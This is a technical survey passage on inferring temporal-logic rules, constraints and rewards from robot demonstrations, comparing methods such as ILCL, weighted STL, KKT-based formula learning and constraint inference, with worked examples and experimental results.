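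Puranic and colleagues tested the graphs on a simulated industrial robot that has to reach a goal among obstacles. They used 30 demonstrations, half of them failures, recorded from a partly trained agent. Robots trained on the resulting reward succeeded in 79% or 90% of trials, depending on the learning algorithm, compared with 81% and 93% for a reward designed by an expert. The researchers also showed 146 people videos of simulated driving and asked them to rank three rules by how the driver behaved. On a scale where 0 means the same ranking and 1 means that every position differs, the learned rankings were 0.475 away from people's rankings, compared with 0.660 for random rankings and 0.724 for those from a standard clustering method. The graphs clearly did better than chance, but a distance of almost one half is weak support for the researchers' claim that the learned rankings match those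 of the participants.

In *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023), Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis update the reward and the policy in a loop, so that the robot can improve on its demonstrations. They add a penalty for uneven scores across the rules. Trajectories with scores of (3, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 1) have the same total, but the gaps between pairs of scores add up to 6 for the first and 2 for the second, so the second ranks higher. The penalty reflects the designers' preference for balance, and it could lead the robot away from what a demonstrator wants if the demonstrator deliberately puts one rule far ahead of the others.

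*Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) puts the weights inside the formula. In weighted signal temporal logic, each part of an "and" or an "or", and each time step, has a positive weight that multiplies its robustness. Multiplying by a positive number never changes the sign of the robustness, which shows whether a trajectory satisfies the formula, so no choice of weights can make a trajectory that breaks the formula score higher than one that satisfies it. Weighted penalties for violations give no such guarantee, because a large enough gain on one norm can outweigh a violation of any other. The paper also rewrites the learning problem so that a standard solver can search for the best weights, where earlier work relied on random sampling or gradient descent.

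*Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (2026) describes the weights as the relative importance of parts of a formula, but their effect depends on whether the trajectory satisfies the formula. Suppose a trajectory satisfies two rules joined by "and" with margins of 2 and 3. If both weights are 1, the score is the smaller margin, 2, so the first rule limits it. Doubling the first rule's weight raises its weighted margin to 4, so the second rule now limits the score, and a robot that maximises it will work on that rule. When both rules are broken, a larger weight instead makes a rule more likely to determine the score.

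Karagulle and colleagues define their method for demonstrations, comparisons and rankings, but test it only on comparisons and rankings. For demonstrations, they propose choosing the weights that give the demonstrated trajectories high scores. If the demonstrations satisfy the formula, raising a weight never lowers their scores, so setting every weight to its upper limit is always an optimal choice. Without a penalty on large weights or a fixed total, this objective can't show which rules matter more to the person. Comparisons provide information about these priorities because they include the trajectories the person rejected.

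One experiment used the finishing orders of Formula 1 races at Monza in 2021, 2022 and 2024 to learn weights, and the 2025 race to test them. When cars that failed to start or finish were left out, the learned formula put 81.7% of pairs of cars in the right order, no better than the 82.5% average for randomly sampled weights. Starting position was the most important part of the formula. When those cars were included, accuracy was 85.3%, against an average of 78.8% for random sampling, and the ranking of the rules changed, with lap times first and starting position third.

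A single set of weights may also fail to describe what people want. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous driving, compares a fixed hierarchy of driving rules with human preferences between pairs of trajectories and finds that they disagree about 20% of the time. The paper attributes much of this to disagreement among people, since the median annotator agrees with the group's preference only about 84% of the time. But hierarchies fitted to particular scenarios matched people's preferences better than a single hierarchy did, and in one scenario the best-fitting hierarchy ranked being understandable to other road users above rules that add to safety. A norm system with one weight per norm can represent this only by splitting a norm into versions for different situations, and in inverse norm conflict resolution each extra norm multiplies the size of the problem.

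## Learning a reward together with the rules

Norm weights cannot express a preference that no norm covers, such as saving battery charge. An apprentice can also learn a reward, but the reward that best explains the demonstrations depends on which actions the rules forbid, and a rule is worth adding only if the reward does not already explain the behaviour. Most researchers avoid this circular dependence by fixing either the rules or the reward.

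### Learning a cost and a formula from the same demonstrations

Chou, Ozay and Berenson try to learn both the reward and the rules. In *Learning temporal logic formulas from suboptimal demonstrations* (2021), the longer journal version of their 2020 paper, they treat the demonstrator as a planner that picks the lowest-cost trajectory that satisfies a formula. The cost, such as path length, is a reward with its sign reversed. The learner may have to infer the weights in the cost, the region where each proposition holds, and the structure of the formula.

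The regions and the cost weights come from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which a locally optimal solution to a constrained problem satisfies. Roughly, these conditions mean that no small change to the solution can lower its cost without breaking a constraint. So if a small change to the demonstrated path would lower its cost, that change must break some constraint, and the constraint's boundary must pass through the point where the path would change.

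For example, suppose a robot travels from (0, 0) to (4, 0) with one stop on the way, and its cost is the sum of the squared lengths of the two legs. Without constraints, it would stop at (2, 0), at a cost of 4 + 4 = 8. The demonstrator stops at (2, 1) instead, at a cost of 5 + 5 = 10. Lowering the stop would reduce the cost at a rate of 4 per unit of height, so there must be a boundary at height 1. Moving the stop slightly left or right would not reduce the cost, so the apprentice can't tell whether the region extends to both sides of the stop or ends there.

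The boundary at height 1 could be the lower edge of a region the robot must visit or the upper edge of an obstacle it must avoid. In the drone test mentioned earlier, the algorithm confused a region with the obstacle in this way when it had a single demonstration. In the example, a second trip between two points at height 3 could show which it is. If the path dips, the robot must be visiting something, because an obstacle below height 1 would not be in its way.

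The same conditions reveal the cost weights. At a point where no boundary is in the way, a small move must raise some terms of the weighted cost as much as it lowers others. If moving a stop slightly would shorten the path at a rate of 2 and sharpen the turns at a rate of 1, the demonstrator must give turning twice the weight of length.

A solver then looks for regions and weights that satisfy the conditions at every step of every demonstration. In the tests, the regions are boxes and the cost is a weighted sum of known terms. People's demonstrations are seldom exactly optimal, so the solver can also look for values that come closest to satisfying the conditions. Chou and colleagues warn that these values may be wrong if the demonstrations are very far from optimal.

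Several sets of regions often fit the demonstrations equally well. If the apprentice already knows the formula's structure and the cost, it can work out which points belong to a given region in every set that fits. A planner that relies only on those points will satisfy the rule whichever set is correct.

### Rejecting formulas by finding cheaper trajectories

The KKT conditions are not enough to find the structure of the formula, because they only concern small changes to the path. A formula that is always true can satisfy them. Chou and colleagues therefore add the stronger assumption that no trajectory satisfying the true formula has a much lower cost than the demonstration. If a robot visits region A and then region B, the rule cannot be "visit A or B", because visiting only one would have had a lower cost.

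When the apprentice knows the cost, the search works as follows:

1. Set a small limit on the size of the formula.
2. Find a formula of that size, with regions for its propositions, that every demonstration satisfies and that passes the KKT conditions.
3. Plan a trajectory that satisfies this candidate formula and is cheaper than the demonstration by more than an agreed margin.
4. If there is such a trajectory, the candidate allows too much. Add the trajectory to a list that the true formula must reject, and return to step 2.
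5. If there is none for any demonstration, return the candidate. If step 2 runs out of candidates, raise the size limit.

This procedure returns the shortest formula that fits, provided that the planner in step 3 always finds a lower-cost trajectory when one exists. The planner in the robot tests is not guaranteed to do so, because it first plans with a simplified model of the robot and then adjusts the result to the real dynamics, and this adjustment can fail.

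The margin allows for suboptimal demonstrators. If a demonstration may cost up to a fraction δ more than the best possible trajectory, the apprentice rejects a candidate only when the planner finds a trajectory that costs less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. In one test, Chou and colleagues estimated δ from 25 attempts at the same task, the best of which had a cost of 3.274. A statistical model of the smallest values gave a cautious estimate of 3.248 for the best possible cost, which makes δ about 0.8%. The true optimum was 3.25. An estimate slightly below the optimum is safe because no trajectory allowed by the true formula then has a cost low enough to get that formula rejected.

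But a wide margin can cause the method to miss rules. In a simulated test with a robot arm, δ was 0.7, so the method rejected a candidate only if it allowed a trajectory whose cost was more than 41% below the demonstration's. At that setting, the method could miss a rule that adds only 20% to the cost of a task.

An optional filter, "spec-optimality", speeds up the search by ruling out many candidate formulas before the planning step. If the demonstrator touches the edge of a region but could get a higher reward without that contact, the formula must fail when the contact is removed. When the demonstrator visits both A and B, "visit A or B" fails this test because the formula would still hold without one of the visits. The filter alone is enough for tasks where the robot has to visit several places in any order, but it doesn't detect rules about order.

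The method's evidence for a rule is what someone gives up to follow it, so it can tell a rule from a habit in some cases where other methods cannot. In the earlier example of the fork and the spoon, Chou and colleagues would need to see someone go out of their way to put the fork down first to infer a rule. A rule leaves no evidence if following it requires giving nothing up. If the shortest route never goes near the server room, the apprentice cannot learn that it is off limits.

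When the cost weights are also unknown, the apprentice cannot tell which trajectories have lower cost. Chou and colleagues add an outer loop that picks weights consistent with the KKT conditions and runs the search above with them. If no formula works, the program excludes a small neighbourhood around those weights and tries others. The true weights are among the possibilities, but there are infinitely many others, so the search may never end.

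### Tests on arms and a drone

In the simulated arm test, a robot arm with seven joints had to press the button on a tap, grasp a cup, and carry it upright to a customer. A person gave two demonstrations in virtual reality. The apprentice knew that the arm should minimize the total squared movement of its joints, and roughly where each region was. Its first candidate formula let the arm visit the button and the cup in either order, and did not require it to hold the cup upright from the moment of grasping. The planner found trajectories with a lower total that used both gaps. The second candidate added the upright rule but still allowed either order. The third was the true formula. Each round took about 30 minutes.

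Both demonstrations also passed through an area where the robot could have handed over the cup, but the learned formula does not include that area. Passing through it did not add to the cost, so nothing led the apprentice to treat it as a requirement.

In the physical test, the arm had to put a can of soup in a box, deliver the box while keeping it upright, and then deliver a packet of crackers. The apprentice had one demonstration in virtual reality and 15 propositions, nine of which were about irrelevant objects. It was again given the regions and the cost, which included a small penalty for holding objects. The search took five minutes and returned the true formula on the 14th candidate. At least two of the rejected candidates required the arm to come close to a mustard bottle at some point. The demonstration met this requirement because the bottle had stood in the demonstrator's way,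 but the arm could save effort by staying away from it.

The search was faster partly because Chou and colleagues fixed how many copies of each operator a formula could use. They allowed exactly the number in the true formula, plus one spare "eventually". A user who did not know the rule would not know these numbers, and a larger allowance would mean a larger search. The formula still worked in a new setting, where the real arm completed the deliveries in a room with different furniture, using a camera to find the objects.

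The apprentice learned a cost in the drone test but not in either arm test. The cost had six weights, three for movement along the axes and three for changes in the rates of rotation. The apprentice knew that each weight was between 0.1 and 1, and the true value of each was 1. One 44-minute run with the spec-optimality filter recovered the regions, formula and cost together. With all four demonstrations, the formula and cost weights matched the true ones.

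This shows that joint learning can work under favourable conditions. The demonstrations minimised a cost of exactly the form the apprentice assumed. The drone could visit the regions in any order, so the apprentice did not need the outer loop, which might never finish. The lower limit of 0.1 also rules out the useless answer in which every weight is zero and all paths are equally good.

### Learning a formula beside a known reward

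Cho and colleagues' method, ILCL, avoids the search over costs because the builder supplies the task reward. It learns through a game in which one player proposes formulas and the other trains policies to obey them.

Suppose an agent's reward increases as it gets closer to a goal. A policy trained for this reward alone goes straight there, while the demonstrators go around a red area. The formula player looks for a formula that every demonstration satisfies but the policy's trajectories violate. The policy player then trains a new policy to maximize reward while satisfying that formula. If the new policy still does something that the demonstrators avoid, such as crossing a blue area too early, the formula player must find a formula that rules this out too.

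The score of a formula is the fraction of the earlier policies' trajectories that break it, minus a penalty for the formula's length. That fraction counts as zero if even one demonstration breaks the formula, so a single careless demonstration could lower the score of a formula that 70 of 100 trajectories break from 0.7 to 0, before the penalty. The recorded trajectories all obeyed the formula in force at the time, so each round concentrates on behaviour that the last formula failed to rule out.

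The formula player uses genetic search, like Kasenberg and Scheutz, but does not require formulas to begin with "always". The search starts from simple formulas, each about one number in the state, such as "the distance to red always stays above some threshold". With ten such numbers, as in the navigation task, there are 860 simple formulas, so the search starts with a sample. It then evolves these formulas, and a separate optimiser sets the thresholds.

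The policy player finds out whether an episode satisfies the formula only when the episode ends, so the agent's state includes the state of the formula's automaton, as in the product MDP. Cho and colleagues also give each action in each state a violation score, equal to the average violation of the recorded episodes that contain it. Actions that occur mostly in episodes that break the formula therefore get high scores. An episode's violation combines a fixed penalty for breaking the formula with the episode's robustness, up to a limit. Training adjusts the weight on violations to keep their average low, so in practice the formula is a soft constraint.

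After several rounds, the apprentice compares the policies with the demonstrations and returns the formula whose policy chooses actions closest to the demonstrator's.

Cho and colleagues tested ILCL in simulation on four tasks. In each unseen environment, the apprentice kept the learned formula but trained a new policy, so these tests measure whether the formula transfers, not whether a policy does.

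| Task | Demonstrations | What the true rule requires | What changes in unseen settings | Violations of the true rule when the agent obeys the learned formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation with areas to avoid | 20 | Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | Larger space, different areas | 1.3% |
| Navigation in order | 20 | Visit red, green and blue in that order | The same | 18.5% |
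| Wiping a surface | 100 | Press hard enough between two points and avoid contact elsewhere | Wavy surfaces | 0% |
| Putting a peg in a shallow hole | 100 | Keep the peg in contact with the hole and the gripper at certain stages | Holes tilted by 45° or 90°, instead of at most 10° | 11.2% |

The last column comes from one example formula per task and counts only trajectories that obey it, so it measures errors in the formula alone. Results are much worse when the policies' errors are included. ILCL's highest violation rate in the training settings was 32.5%, on the first navigation task, and its rate in the unseen peg settings was 63.3%. ILCL still had the lowest rates among the methods tested, and in unseen settings every other method broke the rule in more than 85.9% of episodes, except one that learns rewards for separate stages of a task. That method did better at wiping, but it often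 got stuck at the starting point and did not complete the task.

The gap between 11.2% and 63.3% suggests that most of the violations in the peg task come from training the policy under the formula rather than from the formula itself, although the two figures cover different sets of trajectories. Cho and colleagues partly blame the soft constraint, which lets a policy violate the formula to get a higher reward. They also point out that a single bad time step makes the whole episode count as a violation, and that the violations were shallow. Such violations matter less if the rule is about a few millimetres of contact than if a brief lapse can break the peg.

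Three of the five other methods learn limits on individual states and actions. They cannot express "until", so their failure on these tasks was largely predictable, like that of the standard IRL algorithm in the consent example. The other two infer rewards for multi-stage tasks and had to learn both the task and the restriction. They usually earned less reward than ILCL, even though the researchers gave them extra features to learn from.

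The results therefore provide little evidence about learning a reward. In the wiping task, the given reward already included a bonus for touching the surface, a penalty for pressing too hard and a term for reaching the end point. If a builder left something the demonstrators cared about out of the reward, ILCL could account for it only with a formula. For example, demonstrators who slow down to save battery charge might seem to follow a speed limit.

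A physical robot arm used the formula learned in simulation to insert a peg into holes tilted by −25°, 60° and 90°. It succeeded each time while keeping the contact that the formula required. Each tilt needed about four hours and at most 10,000 steps of further training on the robot. Cho and colleagues present this as a demonstration and do not give violation rates for it.

### Learning from demonstrations under a known formula

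Kyriakis and colleagues take the opposite approach, in which the builder supplies the formula and the rest is learned from demonstrations. Their method starts from maximum causal entropy learning, which finds a policy that matches the demonstrator on chosen features but is otherwise as random as possible.

A feature is a number for each state and action, such as 1 if the agent uses the motor and 0 if it does not. The apprentice adds up the feature's discounted values over each demonstration. If the demonstrator uses the motor at steps 0 and 2, then at γ = 0.9 the total is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. The policy must have the same expected total. Many policies meet this condition, and choosing the most random one avoids assumptions about the demonstrator that the features do not support.

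Kyriakis and colleagues add the condition that the policy must satisfy the formula. Their formulas limit probabilities, like the chance of being near the hole in the earlier grid example. Such a limit is hard to impose directly because the chance of being somewhere at step 5 depends on the policy's choices at all the earlier steps. The algorithm therefore approximates the limits in stages:

1. Find the best policy without the formula.
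2. Check whether it satisfies the formula, and stop if it does.
3. If it does not, add a linear limit on the policy's parameters that excludes this policy, for each basic statement in the formula.
4. Combine these limits according to the structure of the formula. "And" and "always" require all of them, while "or" and "eventually" need at least one.
5. Find the best policy within the limits and return to step 2.

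On the slippery grid with a hole, the policy without a formula had negative robustness on both test rules, which were to avoid the hole and to reach a certain corner. The policies trained under a single rule scored 1.98 and 1.44 on their own rules. The policy trained under both rules scored 1.07 on the two together but only 0.15 and 0.28 on them separately. This is odd because the score for "and" is usually defined as the smaller of the two separate scores, so the sign of each score is easier to trust than its size. The time needed to handle the formula grew roughly in proportion to grid size.

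Matching the demonstrations can conflict with obeying the formula. For example, if one feature records being near the hole, and the demonstrators went there more often than the formula allows, no policy can do both. The builder might leave out such features, so that the learner uses the demonstrations only for matters the formula doesn't cover.

### Using the formula as the reward

A learned formula can also serve as the whole reward, as in *LTL-Based Non-Markovian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Afzal, Gambhir and colleagues, 2023). The apprentice receives acceptable traces, and sometimes unacceptable ones, and looks for a formula that all the acceptable traces satisfy and all the unacceptable ones violate. An agent can then plan to satisfy the formula in the product of the MDP and the formula's automaton.

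Many formulas may separate the two sets of traces, so Afzal and colleagues rank them by how much each part contributes. For "always p or q", a step where both hold counts twice as much as a step where only one does. "Eventually p" scores higher if p happens early. Each extra layer of operators multiplies the score by 0.8, which favours simple formulas.

They tested this on a randomly generated 10 × 10 grid, with 1,000 acceptable and 1,000 unacceptable traces for each target formula, and compared planning for the learned formula with planning for the true one. The average error was 0.031 for a method based on constraint solving, 0.037 for a faster one that lists and prunes formulas, and 0.112 for an existing program called Traces2LTL. However, the faster method used about 200 times as much data as the other two, which could not handle the full set of traces in time.

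The traces came from random movement, which an automaton constrained to satisfy the true formula. They therefore showed no preference for efficiency that could be learned, and a formula alone could not have represented one.

### Alternating between reward and rules

The methods also differ in which part of the explanation contains the purpose of the task.

| Method | Purpose of the task | Efficiency | Restrictions |
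|---|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues | Formula, such as "eventually visit each region" | Learned cost | Formula |
| Cho and colleagues | Given reward, and sometimes the formula | Given reward | Learned formula |
| Kyriakis and colleagues | Features matched to the demonstrations, and sometimes the formula | Features matched to the demonstrations | Given formula |
| Afzal and colleagues | Learned formula | Not represented | Learned formula |

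The same behaviour can thus be represented in either the formula or the reward. Chou and colleagues treat a trip to a coffee machine as part of the formula, but Cho and colleagues would probably write it into the reward before learning starts. A builder who wants to learn both should decide beforehand what belongs in each, for instance by limiting the reward to time, energy and distance.

With that settled, the builder could combine steps from these methods. The following loop is a sketch of the general case, and none of the four methods runs it in full:

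1. Choose a few reward terms, and limit the length of formulas.
2. Fit the weights of the reward terms to the demonstrations, treating the current rules as constraints. At the start there are none.
3. Train or plan the best policy for this reward under the current rules.
4. Collect trajectories from this policy that earn more reward than the demonstrator did from the same starting point.
5. Search for a short rule that the demonstrations satisfy and these trajectories break, and add it to the rules.
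6. Repeat from step 2 until step 4 finds no better trajectories, or no rule excludes them.

The outer loop of Chou and colleagues comes closest to refitting the reward after each new rule, but it discards failed cost weights and tries others instead. If the apprentice refits the reward, it also has to recheck the trajectories from earlier rounds, because a trajectory that was better than the demonstration under the old reward may be worse under the new one. In that case, the demonstrator's failure to take it is no longer evidence for a rule. ILCL does not have this problem because its reward never changes.

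Step 5 could tolerate occasional mistakes by the demonstrator if it used the violation cost instead of requiring every demonstration to satisfy the rule. The apprentice would then have to weigh violations of each rule against the reward, which adds one unknown weight per rule.

The loop can go wrong in two typical ways. The first is that the learned reward explains behavior that actually comes from a rule, so the loop never learns the rule. Suppose the corridor robot always waits ten minutes for an occupant to open the door. Each minute of waiting has a penalty of 1, and the apprentice is free to choose the penalty for pushing the door. In step 2 it may set this penalty at 12, which fully explains the waiting because ten minutes of waiting adds up to only 10. Step 4 then finds no better trajectory, and the loop ends without a rule. If the occupant is later half an hour late, the penalty for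 waiting is 30, so the apprentice pushes the door open.

If the builder has measured the cost of pushing as 4, the reward cannot explain the waiting. Step 4 finds that pushing the door would save 6, and step 5 can add the rule ¬*inside* U *doorOpen*, which keeps the robot outside however late the occupant is.

The opposite failure is learning a rule that encodes the goal, which the reward should represent. An apprentice that searches for rules before it fits a reward might learn that the robot must always be inside a room one step after its door opens. Every demonstration satisfies this rule, but the rule constrains the robot's movements so tightly that any penalty for delay, including zero, fits the demonstrations equally well. In a building where two doors open at once, the robot cannot obey the rule for both rooms, and the learned reward gives it no reason to start with the dirtier one.

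## Telling whether a rule or a reward explains the behaviour

An apprentice that fits rules and a reward together must decide which explains each piece of behaviour. In the loop sketched above, a freely chosen penalty on pushing doors hid a rule about doors, and a rule about entering rooms hid a goal. More data would have exposed both mistakes. In other cases, the rule and the reward are two ways of writing the same explanation, and no amount of data can separate them.

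### When the norm and the reward are the same

Take a norm G p, where p is a fact about the current state, such as "the robot is off the grass". The steps to leave out are those where p is false, so a norm with weight w adds

w · (the sum of γᵗ over all steps t at which p is false)

to the total cost. Now drop the norm and give the agent a reward of −w in every state where p is false and 0 elsewhere. On every trajectory, the discounted sum of this reward is the same number with the sign reversed. If one apprentice reports the norm "always keep off the grass" with a weight of 3, and another reports a reward of −3 for each step on the grass, they have found the same thing. Changing the goal or the layout will not separate them, because their predictions agree everywhere.

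The SlimChance demonstrator, which follows G *good*, is an example of this case. The CleaningWorld rule is not, because it contains "next" and "until", but Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that a high reward whenever the room is clean would also explain the behaviour there.

Whether the norm G p ("p always holds") is equivalent to a penalty on states where p is false depends on how the apprentice scores violations. If no amount of reward can justify a violation, no finite penalty is equivalent to the norm, although in a single environment a large enough penalty usually produces the same behaviour. The equivalence also fails if the apprentice scores violations by robustness, because the robustness of G p depends on the worst moment, which a sum of state rewards cannot isolate.

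### Where a reward on position fails

Suppose a robot passes the same fork in a corridor twice, each time on its way to the same storeroom. It visits a green tile between the two passes. At the fork it can cross a blue tile or take a detour that costs 2 more. On the first pass it takes the detour, and on the second it crosses the blue tile.

No single penalty on blue tiles makes both choices strictly better than their alternatives, because the first requires a penalty above 2 and the second requires one below 2. A penalty of exactly 2 makes the two routes equally good, but then the reward doesn't predict which one the robot will take, and choosing at random would fit it just as well. If the robot later crosses another blue tile to save only 1, a penalty of 2 no longer explains its behaviour either.

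Adjusting the rewards on other tiles does not help. If the reward depends only on the robot's position, the best total it can expect from the fork onwards is the same on both passes, so whichever route is strictly better on the first pass is also strictly better on the second.

The rule "avoid blue until green" explains both choices. So does a reward with memory, which adds one bit to the state to record whether the robot has visited green, and penalises blue tiles only until then. The two explanations are the same, because the weighted penalty for violating the rule is also a penalty on blue tiles before the robot visits green.

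The two passes therefore show that the robot's history matters, but not whether the norm or the reward depends on it. They also leave open whether the robot would cross the blue tile early to save 20 instead of 2. The second question matters more in practice, because a hard rule would still stop the robot and a penalty of 3 would not. Even the evidence that history matters depends on the robot happening to revisit the fork. If the blue tile were never on its way after green, "never cross blue" would fit equally well.

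### Norms for a demonstrator that follows none

An apprentice that searches for norms will return some even when the demonstrator has none in mind. Kasenberg and colleagues asked in 2018 how much harm this does. They compared norm inference with IRL by treating the choice between them as a wager, made by a designer who doesn't know what drives the demonstrator.

| Apprentice | Demonstrator maximises a reward | Demonstrator follows a norm |
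|---|---|---|
| IRL | Assumed to work, without an experiment | Wrong action on 30% to 70% of steps in the consent test |
| Norm inference | Tested on random rewards | No experiment; expected to find the norm in principle, but slowly |

The researchers argue that norm inference is the safer choice because it can be useful in both columns, while IRL cannot represent the consent norm. But they ran experiments for only two of the four cells, and they did not run norm inference on the consent norm, which is long enough to make the search slow.

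The random-reward experiment used a grid of 16 cells in which a move goes astray 20% of the time. In each of 50 trials, a reward for every cell was drawn from a standard normal distribution and the best policy was computed. The demonstrator followed this policy for 30 trajectories of 30 steps. The apprentice had one proposition per cell, searched for Pareto-efficient norms, and then planned and acted on each one.

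Kasenberg and colleagues plotted each apprentice's reward against the demonstrator's. Many of the points lie close to the line where the two rewards are equal, and the researchers conclude that norm inference often came close to the best policy. They do not report an average shortfall or compare the apprentices with one that acts at random.

The result is not very surprising, because with a fixed reward on each cell, the best plan is usually to go to a good part of the grid and stay around there. A norm such as "always be in one of these two cells" describes that plan well. Since this norm depends only on the current state, it can also be written as a reward on those two cells. If the search mostly returned norms of this kind, the apprentice was in effect doing a coarse form of IRL.

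Kasenberg and colleagues compare attributing a norm to a demonstrator with what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means predicting what an object will do by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett holds that this stance can be useful even when the object has no beliefs or desires. Kasenberg and colleagues argue that, similarly, a norm may help an observer predict and discuss the behaviour whether or not it drives the demonstrator.

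That is reasonable as long as the environment stays the same, as it did in their test. If the rewards moved to other cells, a demonstrator that maximises reward would follow them, but an apprentice with the norm "always be in one of these two cells" would stay in the old ones. The researchers leave open what a designer loses by inferring norms from a reward-maximiser or a reward from a norm-follower.

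### What a single environment leaves open

Suppose the demonstrator has both a reward R and a rule. Let c be 1 where the rule is broken and 0 elsewhere, and let λ be the weight of the rule. The demonstrator maximises the discounted sum of R − λc, so its behaviour depends only on this difference.

A hospital robot might never use a certain lift, for example. The lift may be worth 3 to the robot, with a rule of weight 8 against using it, or it may be slow and unreliable, worth −5, with no rule. The net value is −5 in both cases, as it would be if the lift were worth 10 and the rule had a weight of 15. An apprentice that sees the robot only in this hospital, and does not know what the lift is worth, cannot tell which explanation is right.

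Even the difference is not fully recoverable. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a proof that maximum causal entropy IRL recovers the reward only up to potential shaping. Shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an endless run, the discounted additions sum to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so shaping does not change the ranking of policies.

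This can put a penalty in the wrong place. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 3 for entering a blue tile has the same effect as a penalty of 3.33 for leaving it and none for entering it. A designer who checked the learned reward for forbidden tiles might conclude that blue tiles were allowed and the tiles next to them were forbidden.

If the builder knows R, the first ambiguity goes away, because the apprentice can subtract R and treat what remains as the penalty. Researchers call this problem constraint inference or inverse constrained reinforcement learning. Most of their work covers constraints on states and actions, without temporal logic, but the results carry over to norms once the state includes the automaton's current state.

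### Does learning a constraint reduce to learning a reward?

The usual algorithm for constraint inference has three nested parts. The innermost finds the best policy for R − λc, the middle one raises or lowers λ until the policy respects the constraint, and the outermost changes c so that it separates the demonstrator from the policies found so far. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the middle part is unnecessary.

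Their reasoning is that λ only rescales c. If the set of candidate costs contains every non-negative multiple of each of its members, searching over c already covers everything λ could do. Under some further conditions on how the costs and rewards depend on features, they prove the whole problem is an instance of IRL with a known reward built in. A set of yes-or-no constraints does not meet the condition on multiples, because three times a yes-or-no function is no longer a yes-or-no function. Norms with adjustable weights meet this condition, so a separate multiplier would be redundant for them too.

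Hugessen and colleagues tested this on five simulated robots, including a four-legged one and an inverted pendulum, with five random seeds each. They measured the reward earned before the first violation and the share of episodes with any violation, and summarised each in four ways, such as the mean and the median. Plain IRL had violations in a smaller share of episodes than the standard three-part method, and the difference was statistically significant on three of the four summaries. With some changes to stabilise training, it also earned more reward, and that difference was statistically significant on all four.

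For one of the robots, they also tried demonstrations that contained violations. When 20% of the trajectories were unsafe, IRL earned significantly more reward than the three-part method. At 50% and 80%, IRL's lead was within the noise. Both methods kept violations near zero at all three levels.

Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely clean. Their method and the older one used different underlying reinforcement learning algorithms, and results varied a lot between seeds. Most of the constraints limited how far the robot could go in one direction. Those are norms of the form G p, which a penalty on states can represent exactly. So the tests show that the simpler method is easier to train in a case where the rule and reward explanations were bound to agree.

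In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare the effects of moving a learned constraint and a learned "reward correction" to a new environment. The reward correction is a number to add to the known reward in each state and action.

The correction needs less data than the constraint. Yue and colleagues derive upper limits on the number of samples each method needs, and the limit for the constraint is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. The actual gap could be smaller, since these are only upper limits. Learning the constraint takes more data because it requires working out whether each action the demonstrator avoided would have earned more than what the demonstrator did. If so, the action must break a constraint, but otherwise the demonstrator may simply have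 had no use for it.

The correction is less reliable when the environment changes, however. Yue and colleagues illustrate this with two paths, here with their free parameter set to 0.5. In the original environment, the path through an unsafe state earns 2 and the safe path earns 1. The demonstrator takes the safe path, so the apprentice learns a correction of −1.5 for the unsafe state, which lowers the unsafe path's reward to 0.5. In the new environment, the unsafe path earns 2.5 and the safe path earns 0.5. The correction lowers the unsafe path's reward only to 1, so the apprentice takes it. An apprentice that had learned the rule "never enter this state" would take the safe path.

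They then tested both methods on four grids and on new versions of them, in which the agent's moves were random 10% of the time instead of 5% and the reward at the goal rose from 1 to 2, 7, 7 and 15. The corrections were faster to learn in the original grids but led to unsafe policies in the new ones. Under the learned constraints, violations fell to zero and the agent earned about as much as the expert.

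These results don't necessarily contradict those of Hugessen and colleagues, because Yue and colleagues keep the size of the correction fixed, while Hugessen and colleagues propose to carry over only its pattern across states and find a new multiplier for each new task. In the two-path example, doubling the correction to −3 would bring the unsafe path down to −0.5 and make the apprentice safe again. Rescaling works only if the learned cost is close to zero wherever the demonstrator went, since the multiplier would otherwise increase penalties on harmless states too. Hugessen and colleagues add a training term that pushes the cost towards zero there.

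Whether to rescale depends on what the demonstrator would do, and neither method can learn that from one environment. The expert never broke the constraints in Yue and colleagues' grids, which favoured the method that assumes an absolute constraint. If the demonstrator avoids the unsafe state only because cleaning up afterwards costs 1.5, the fixed correction makes the right prediction in the new environment, and the absolute constraint is needlessly strict. Yue and colleagues also consider soft constraints, which allow a limited total of violations and so no longer guarantee safety. They argue that a learned cost still transfers better than a correction, because changes in the reward affect it less.

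### Several tasks under the same rules

Rules and rewards are easier to tell apart when the demonstrator has several goals. A robot that never uses the lift may be avoiding it because the lift is slow. If the robot also takes the stairs when carrying blood to an emergency on the top floor, even though this takes several minutes longer, a rule becomes much more plausible.

An apprentice that does not know the rewards could still explain the avoidance by adding the same penalty to the reward for every task. One shared rule is a simpler explanation. The apprentice therefore needs either a preference for simplicity or knowledge of the rewards, as well as the additional tasks.

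In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) assume that the apprentice knows the cost function of every task. As in their later search for formulas, they treat trajectories with a lower cost than the demonstrations as forbidden. They then use a solver to look for a region that every forbidden trajectory enters and no demonstration enters. The region is the same for every task, so each task further narrows down what it can be.

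Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, also assume known rewards but use a game between a policy player and a constraint player, much like ILCL. They explain why a single task tends to produce constraints that are too strict. A learner that acts partly at random will sometimes visit each state it can reach. The constraint player is rewarded for distinguishing the learner from the demonstrator, so it gains by forbidding every state the demonstrator did not visit. For example, if the demonstrator makes toast without opening the fridge, the learner may learn that the fridge is off limits and will then be unable to fetch milk.

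When the demonstrations cover several tasks, a single constraint has to fit all of them. If somebody opens the fridge to fetch milk in one demonstration, the constraint cannot forbid opening the fridge. Breaking a plate remains forbidden because nobody does it in any task, even where careless handling would save time.

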